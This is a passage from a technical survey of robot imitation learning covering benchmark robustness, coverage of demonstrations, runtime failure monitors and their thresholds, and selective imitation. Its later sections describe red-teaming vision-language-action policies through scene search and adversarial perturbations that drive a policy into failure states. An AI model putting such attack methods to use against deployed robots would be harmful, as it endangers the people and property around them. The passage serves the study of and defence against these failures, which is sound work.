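Several benchmarks change the scene before the policy starts. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's standard test uses almost the same scenes as its training data, with objects shifted too little for a person to notice. When they moved the objects more than 0.2 simulator units, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at up to about 0.4 units. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, a policy still reached for its usual position.

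Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven factors separately. The table gives success rates for four of the ten policies they tested.

| Policy | Original scene | Camera moved | Robot's starting position changed | Objects moved or added | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.6% |
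| π0-Fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 73.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 59.1% |

Most of these changes are environment shifts, since a robot's mistakes do not move its camera or dim the lights. The changed starting position is the closest to learner-induced shift, because everything else stays the same and a small error could bring the arm into a similar position in the middle of a task. Logs from ordinary rollouts would show whether this happens.

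More varied training data helped with some factors much more than others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting positions. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) later reported 66.0% with changed starting positions, using a different approach. According to *RoboSeed*, ABot-M0 reached 80.0% over the whole of LIBERO-Plus without training on it, compared with 96.8% on the original tasks. The 80.0% is based on one attempt at each of 10,030 variants, so the average is precise but the success rate on any one variant is very uncertain.

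A policy may also pass such a test for the wrong reason. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 81.5% of tasks when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions. But on one set of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot tended to carry out the original task. A robustness test therefore needs some cases in which the right action changes.

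Testing one factor at a time can miss holes where two changes meet. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate in the original scene, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with each change alone, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. If each change reduced success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, then

$$s_{11}=\frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

If a policy succeeds in 90% of trials originally, 60% after one change and 75% after another, we would expect it to succeed in 50% with both changes, assuming they act independently (0.90 × 60/90 × 75/90). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials per condition, and consistently found lower success rates than this calculation predicts.

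Larger changes are not always harder for a policy. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each change at three levels of severity. One version of the GR00T model scored 63.0, 46.0 and 29.0 as the camera moved farther from its usual position, but 72.0, 78.5 and 81.5 as the number or strength of distracting objects increased. Testing only the most severe level would have overstated how well this policy handles distracting objects.

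### Searching for failures

A benchmark can only include changes its designers have thought of. An automated search can look for others by running the policy in one scene, altering the scene, and keeping the changes that worsen its performance. Searching only for the worst result tends to find many versions of one failure, so *quality-diversity* search keeps a collection of different scenes and looks for a strong example of each kind. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies this method to three robot policies in LIBERO, then trains each policy further on its own successful runs from the search. The paper reports more varied test scenes and larger gains in robustness than the comparison methods produced.

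*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) searches for small changes in an object's shape. A vision-language model chooses points on the object to push or pull, and an optimizer adjusts them until the policy fails. In grasping, insertion and handling jointed objects, this search exposed severe failures that standard tests had missed.

A search that finds failures in 200 of 1,000 scenes does not show that the robot fails 20% of the time, because the search may have concentrated on a region that the robot would almost never encounter. Engineers still need ordinary rollouts to estimate how often such scenes occur. Both of these methods also change the surroundings, so a failure they find may involve an environment shift instead of a mistake by the learner. To look for learner-induced holes, the search could vary the robot's position in the middle of a task and run the expert from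 every state where the learner fails.

### Measuring what the demonstrations cover

Looking for gaps in the demonstrations themselves would take less work. Cowling used the camera images to work out where the ball lay at the start of every demonstration and test. The typical distance from a held-out ball position to the nearest training position was 19 millimeters with 12 demonstrations and 5 millimeters with 200.

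The distance to the nearest training ball was only a weak guide to success. With 12 demonstrations, the robots tended to do worse at positions far from any training ball (a rank correlation of −0.53 between distance and success). With 200, this relationship disappeared. At one position, success was only 22% across all the policies and amounts of data. Even with 200 demonstrations, this position was a gap in the data in the sense that it lay outside the area spanned by the training balls, but a training ball was only six millimeters away. The ball was also partly out of the camera's view there, which may have caused the failures.

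*OneDemo* (2026) measures coverage by the range that contains 95% of the values of each object's position and orientation. These ranges can hide missing combinations of values. If a mug is always either near and on the left or far and on the right, the demonstrations cover the full range in both directions but never include a mug that is far and on the left.

*OneDemo* also separates variety in the situations from variety in the robot's movements. Its generated demonstrations covered nearly the same range of object positions as an existing dataset, but the robot's movements were more consistent, and policies trained on them succeeded more often on all nine tasks. *DiscoDemo* (2026) similarly found that coverage over a whole dataset predicted success better than the variety of movements from one fixed start. It compared only seven ways of generating data for each task, so the individual correlations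 are uncertain. Both results suggest that it is more useful to show the expert in more situations than to show more ways to act in the same situation.

Other measures compare each step of a rollout with the recordings. *RESample* (2025) defines the support for a state-action pair x as

$$S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\big[k(x,x')\big],$$

where 𝒟 is the set of successful demonstrations and k is a similarity score that is high for nearly identical pairs. Since comparing every step with every recording would take too long, a neural network estimates the result. The average reflects how common a situation is, so a correct recovery that appears in only one demonstration will have low support even though the recordings show exactly what to do.

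A high score can be just as misleading. Many arms in Cowling's study got stuck in the resting position, yet any measure of distance from the recordings would rate that position as thoroughly covered, because comparing single images does not take time into account.

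## Can a deployed policy notice that it has left the demonstrated states?

During a test, engineers can ask the expert what it would have done, or wait to see how the rollout ends. A deployed robot has neither piece of information when it has to act, so engineers add a *runtime monitor*, a program that calculates a score at every decision and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score usually measures how unfamiliar the situation is or how much the policy's possible actions vary. Neither measure is the same as the risk of failure, so monitors miss some failures and interrupt some runs that would have succeeded.

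### What a monitor can measure

One score a monitor can use is the distance between the current observation and the training data. It can search for the most similar recordings, or avoid the search by using two networks. The first network has fixed random weights, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's outputs on the training data. The second network was not trained on unfamiliar observations, so its outputs differ from the first's there, and the size of the difference serves as the score. This method is called random network distillation (RND).

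A new object beside a towel makes the view unfamiliar but doesn't necessarily make the towel harder to fold. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore passes each anomaly to a vision-language model, which discards those that don't threaten the task. The filter would not have helped with Cowling's stuck arms, because their resting position was familiar and would have produced no anomaly to check.

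Another score is the disagreement within an *ensemble*, a set of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. The networks agree in the middle of the lane, where the recordings determine the steering angle, but may disagree at the edge. However, if they have all learned to rely on the brake light, they will make the same mistake and keep braking on a clear road. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when one network would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right.

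The same difficulty arises when a monitor draws many actions from a single policy that acts partly at random. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy instead of the actions' overall spread. Suppose we sort steering angles into 20 bins. If the samples split evenly between two distant bins, the spread is large but the entropy is only 0.69, compared with 3.0 if the samples cover all 20 bins evenly.

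A monitor can also compare successive predictions. If a policy predicts ten actions and executes five, its next prediction overlaps with the last five of the old one. STAC, a monitor based on this idea, raises an alarm when the overlapping parts differ too much over the course of a run. A policy may look inconsistent when it has just chosen between left and right, and a policy that keeps predicting "stay still" is consistent even though the arm is stuck. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the differences can become too large in fast-changing environments, and suggests executing fewer actions between predictions.

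Finally, a detector can learn what the policy's own successful rollouts look like. These include small deviations that the policy corrected, so the detector need not treat every departure from the expert's path as a problem. But a run can look normal until the next action ruins it, for example when a gripper is about to close just short of a handle. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to estimate risk from the current image and another to predict how the planned actions will change that estimate. This detector needs both successful and failed rollouts for training.

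### Setting the threshold

Suppose a monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. If alarms at different steps are independent, the share of flawless 100-step episodes that it stops is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Keeping the share of episodes with a false alarm to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step. In practice, neighboring steps have similar scores, so false alarms tend to cluster in fewer episodes.

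*Conformal prediction* avoids the independence assumption by setting one threshold for the whole episode. In the simplest version, we collect 99 successful rollouts, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these scores. A new successful rollout is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its highest score exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. With only ten rollouts, the number Römer and colleagues had for each of their two real-robot tasks, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

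The guarantee covers only successes under the conditions of the original rollouts, and it doesn't limit the number of missed failures. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested real robots with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new color. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, some monitors raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. Thresholds set from successes under the new conditions were meant to correct this, but engineers would have to collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues suggest that some flagged successes were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures.

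### How many failures the detectors catch

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for detecting failures in FAIL-Detect, a system that needs no examples of failure. They left out ensembles because these are slow and random network distillation (RND) had done better in earlier work. In simulation, they tested ordinary runs and runs in which the camera moved up by ten centimeters partway through. In tests with real robots folding a towel, a person sometimes pulled the towel after the first fold.

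The measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Random alarms would score 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. logpZO, which learns the distribution of ordinary observations, was the most consistent method. It usually raised the alarm before an average successful run would have ended, while STAC usually raised it after that point.

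Römer and colleagues combined a random network distillation (RND) score for observations with the entropy of the actions. The table shows averages over five tasks and gives the alarm time as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successes interrupted | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, more sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, conformal threshold over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
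| Either score high, conformal constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score high, more sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The thresholds were set to interrupt 1% to 10% of successes. The actual rates are higher partly because the tests included successes under changed conditions, and the more sensitive threshold has no guarantee for whole episodes.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads a policy's internal features and learns from successes and failures. The paper tests it on tasks absent from the detector's training and reports how often it scores a random failed run above a random successful one, for which chance is again 50%. One version reached 78% on new simulated tasks and 81% on the training tasks. On the new tasks, the best distance score reached 74% and RND reached 66%.

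Liu and colleagues ran several detectors on the same policies in ten long simulated tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.6% of its runs and π0 in 80.4%. They counted a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the episode (100%).

| Detector | OpenVLA: balanced accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: balanced accuracy | π0: alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 71.5% | 60% | 87.4% | 41% |
| logpZO | 53.1% | 81% | 86.2% | 45% |
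| RND and entropy combined | 80.8% | 81% | 86.6% | 52% |
| STAC | not applicable | not applicable | 57.8% | 24% |
| *SAFE*, simpler version | 68.7% | 64% | 86.9% | 38% |
| ReAP | 77.0% | 33% | 86.5% | 40% |

On π0, five of the six detectors were almost equally accurate. On OpenVLA, logpZO was barely better than chance, so a good result with one policy doesn't show that a detector will work with another.

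We also can't tell how much warning an alarm gave just from knowing that it came 40% of the way through an episode, because the failure may already have happened by then. *SAFE* used human annotations of when each failed run went wrong, and reports that its detector could raise accurate alarms early in a run, potentially before the failure.

Episode length can also make a detector look better than it is. Failed runs often continue to the time limit, so a score that adds up over time will be high for them even if it measures only run length. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports that counting steps perfectly separated failures from successes in one set of simulated tests. A monitor that raised an alarm when the arm had stopped moving scored 0.979, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.637 when the test covered only the early part of each run.

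### Is an alarm worth acting on?

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also measured whether alarms came in time. They saved the simulator and policy states throughout each run, then restarted the failed runs several times from each saved state. Of 66 failed runs by the policy OpenVLA-OFT, only 14 contained a state from which the policy would probably have succeeded by continuing. The last such state came at a median of step 44 of 220. The monitor for lack of movement raised its alarms in failed runs at step 133 on average. Random alarms would often have been late too, because the chance to recover usually disappeared early.

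A late alarm can still save time if the robot stops and starts again. To see whether this is worthwhile, the researchers set the cost of a reset at 1 and the running time of a typical success at 0.1. About 13.7% of runs failed, and each failure used 220 steps, at a cost of 0.23. These runs needed a reset anyway, so a perfect detector that stopped them at the first step would save only the 0.23. A false alarm costs a reset and another attempt, about 1.3 in total. If f is the share of successes interrupted by the detector, the savings and losses are equal when

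$$0.137\times0.227=0.863\times1.297\,f,\qquad f\approx2.8\%.$$

Depending on when false alarms occur, the limit on their rate is 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5. The monitor for lack of movement raised alarms late and missed some failures, so its limit with OpenVLA-OFT was only 1.0%. Its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. For a detector modeled on *SAFE*, the same target produced a rate of 26.5%. No monitor clearly reduced costs for these two policies, although some did for a deliberately weakened policy that failed more often.

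These limits depend heavily on how bad a failure is. In the tests, every failure was a simulated robot running out of time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to two resets, and the perfect detector prevented that damage, the detector could interrupt up to about 22% of successes before the interruptions outweighed the benefit.

### A policy that learns when to stop

The detectors above provide no guarantee about the harm a policy does before they raise an alarm. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, prove such a guarantee for *selective imitation*, in which the learner may stop partway through an episode. They consider a change in the environment's dynamics, so that the same action leads to different states, as when a road ices over.

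The learner receives recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment. From the test environment it receives only the expert's states, like dashcam footage without the steering angles. It never sees the costs. It must return a policy π and a rule that determines the step τ at which to stop, and the pair must meet two conditions:

- *Completeness:* in the training environment, it stops early in at most a share ε of episodes.
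- *Soundness:* in the test environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's by at most ε, where the same rule decides when to stop counting the expert's cost.

A policy that always stops at once is sound, and one that never stops is complete, so neither condition is enough alone.

For deterministic policies, the method starts with all the policies in Π that match every labeled recording. One of these policies drives the car, and a few others serve as *validators*. The car stops at the first state where any validator would act differently from the driver. Using every matching policy as a validator would be safe, because the expert is one of them, but the car might stop constantly.

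A symmetry argument shows why a few validators are enough. If K validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driver. The challenger therefore disagrees before all the validators with probability at most 1/(K + 1). Goel and colleagues extend this to a way of choosing validators that works against any challenger, including the unknown expert. Their method uses the state-only recordings to find where the policies disagree. These recordings are relevant because the driver and the expert pass through the same states until the driver first departs from the expert.

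Let m be the number of labeled recordings, n the number of state-only recordings, R the highest possible cost of an episode, L the logarithm of the number of policies in Π, and η a tolerance that we choose. Leaving out a small term for inexact computation, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{early stops in training}\le\frac{2Z}{m},\qquad \text{extra cost in test}\le R\left(\eta+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta Z}{n}}+\frac{3Z}{n}\right),$$

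$$Z=\big(\lceil\log_2(5/\delta)\rceil\lceil2/\eta\rceil+1\big)L+\log(5/\delta).$$

The horizon matters only through R and L, as in the result of Foster and colleagues, but this guarantee requires far more data. In the earlier example with a million candidate policies and a 1% risk, 1,000 recordings were enough for ordinary cloning, while here 1,000 of each kind give no useful guarantee. With 100,000 of each and η = 0.1, the policy stops early in at most 5% of training episodes, and its extra cost in the test environment is at most about 25% of R.

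The theorem doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the test environment. Goel and colleagues can bound that frequency only if the two environments are similar. In a blizzard, the car might stop at the first decision of every drive and still satisfy both conditions.

The result also requires Π to contain the expert's policy. A version for misspecified learners has errors of order √Δ, even with unlimited recordings, where Δ is the share of episodes in which the best policy in Π departs from the expert at least once. Even an error rate of 0.1% per decision makes Δ about 95% over 3,000 independent decisions, so the guarantee is useless. The method is also poorly suited to continuous actions, because it requires exact agreement. A version for policies that act partly at random adds up small differences and stops when the total passes a threshold. The number of labeled recordings must then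 grow at least in proportion to 1/ε³, even for a single decision.

Goel and colleagues tried a simplified version in a lunar-landing game, using 30 labeled recordings without wind and 30 state-only recordings with wind. With a suitable threshold, three validators rarely interrupted landings in calm air but often interrupted them in wind. After an interruption, a controller took over, and the combined cost was lower than when the learner landed alone.

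### What happens after the alarm

The soundness condition ignores everything that happens after the policy stops, so a car that halts in the fast lane could satisfy it. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyze a handoff in which the expert finishes the episode and the total cost counts. This penalizes a learner for handing over in a state where recovery adds a lot to that total.

Their analysis assumes that the expert takes over at once. If a human driver needs five seconds to take the wheel, a car traveling at 36 kilometers an hour covers 50 meters in that time. The monitored policy might still be driving then, in the state that caused the alarm. The car could pull over instead of waiting for the driver, but it needs a policy for that too, which may have had no more training on ice than the first one.

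An alarm can help or harm depending on the response it triggers. For a robot holding a glass, freezing is often safe but opening the gripper is not. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a fixed maneuver in which the arm paused, lowered and released any object it appeared to be holding, moved back, and returned control to the policy. When the robot could either continue or perform this maneuver, 34 of the 66 failures contained a recoverable state, up from 14 with continuing alone. But for a policy weakened by strong random disturbances, the maneuver alone made only 41 of 87 failures recoverable, compared with 51 when the policy continued.

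### Deliberate disturbances

Suppose a robot enters a coverage hole in 1% of its rollouts and fails in 60% of those. The hole then causes failures in 0.6% of all rollouts, which engineers might accept. If someone can make the robot enter the hole every time, the failure rate rises to 60%. That person doesn't have to control the robot afterwards, because the policy's own errors cause the failure. The disturbance may be over before anything visibly goes wrong.

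Average success rates are a poor measure of security because they weight each state by how often it occurs by accident. A monitor's false-alarm guarantee is also a poor measure, because it covers only ordinary successful runs. Demonstrations of recovery can remove some vulnerabilities. When a person pulled the towel during folding tests by Xu and colleagues, the robot sometimes still finished the task, and its training data had included some similar recoveries.

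In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested five kinds of imitation policy, from plain behavior cloning to Diffusion Policy, against adversarial perturbations, which are disturbances designed to make a model fail. The attackers had full, partial or no access to the policy's inner workings. Most of the policies were highly vulnerable. Perturbations designed for one algorithm also worked against others, so keeping a policy's details secret offers limited protection.
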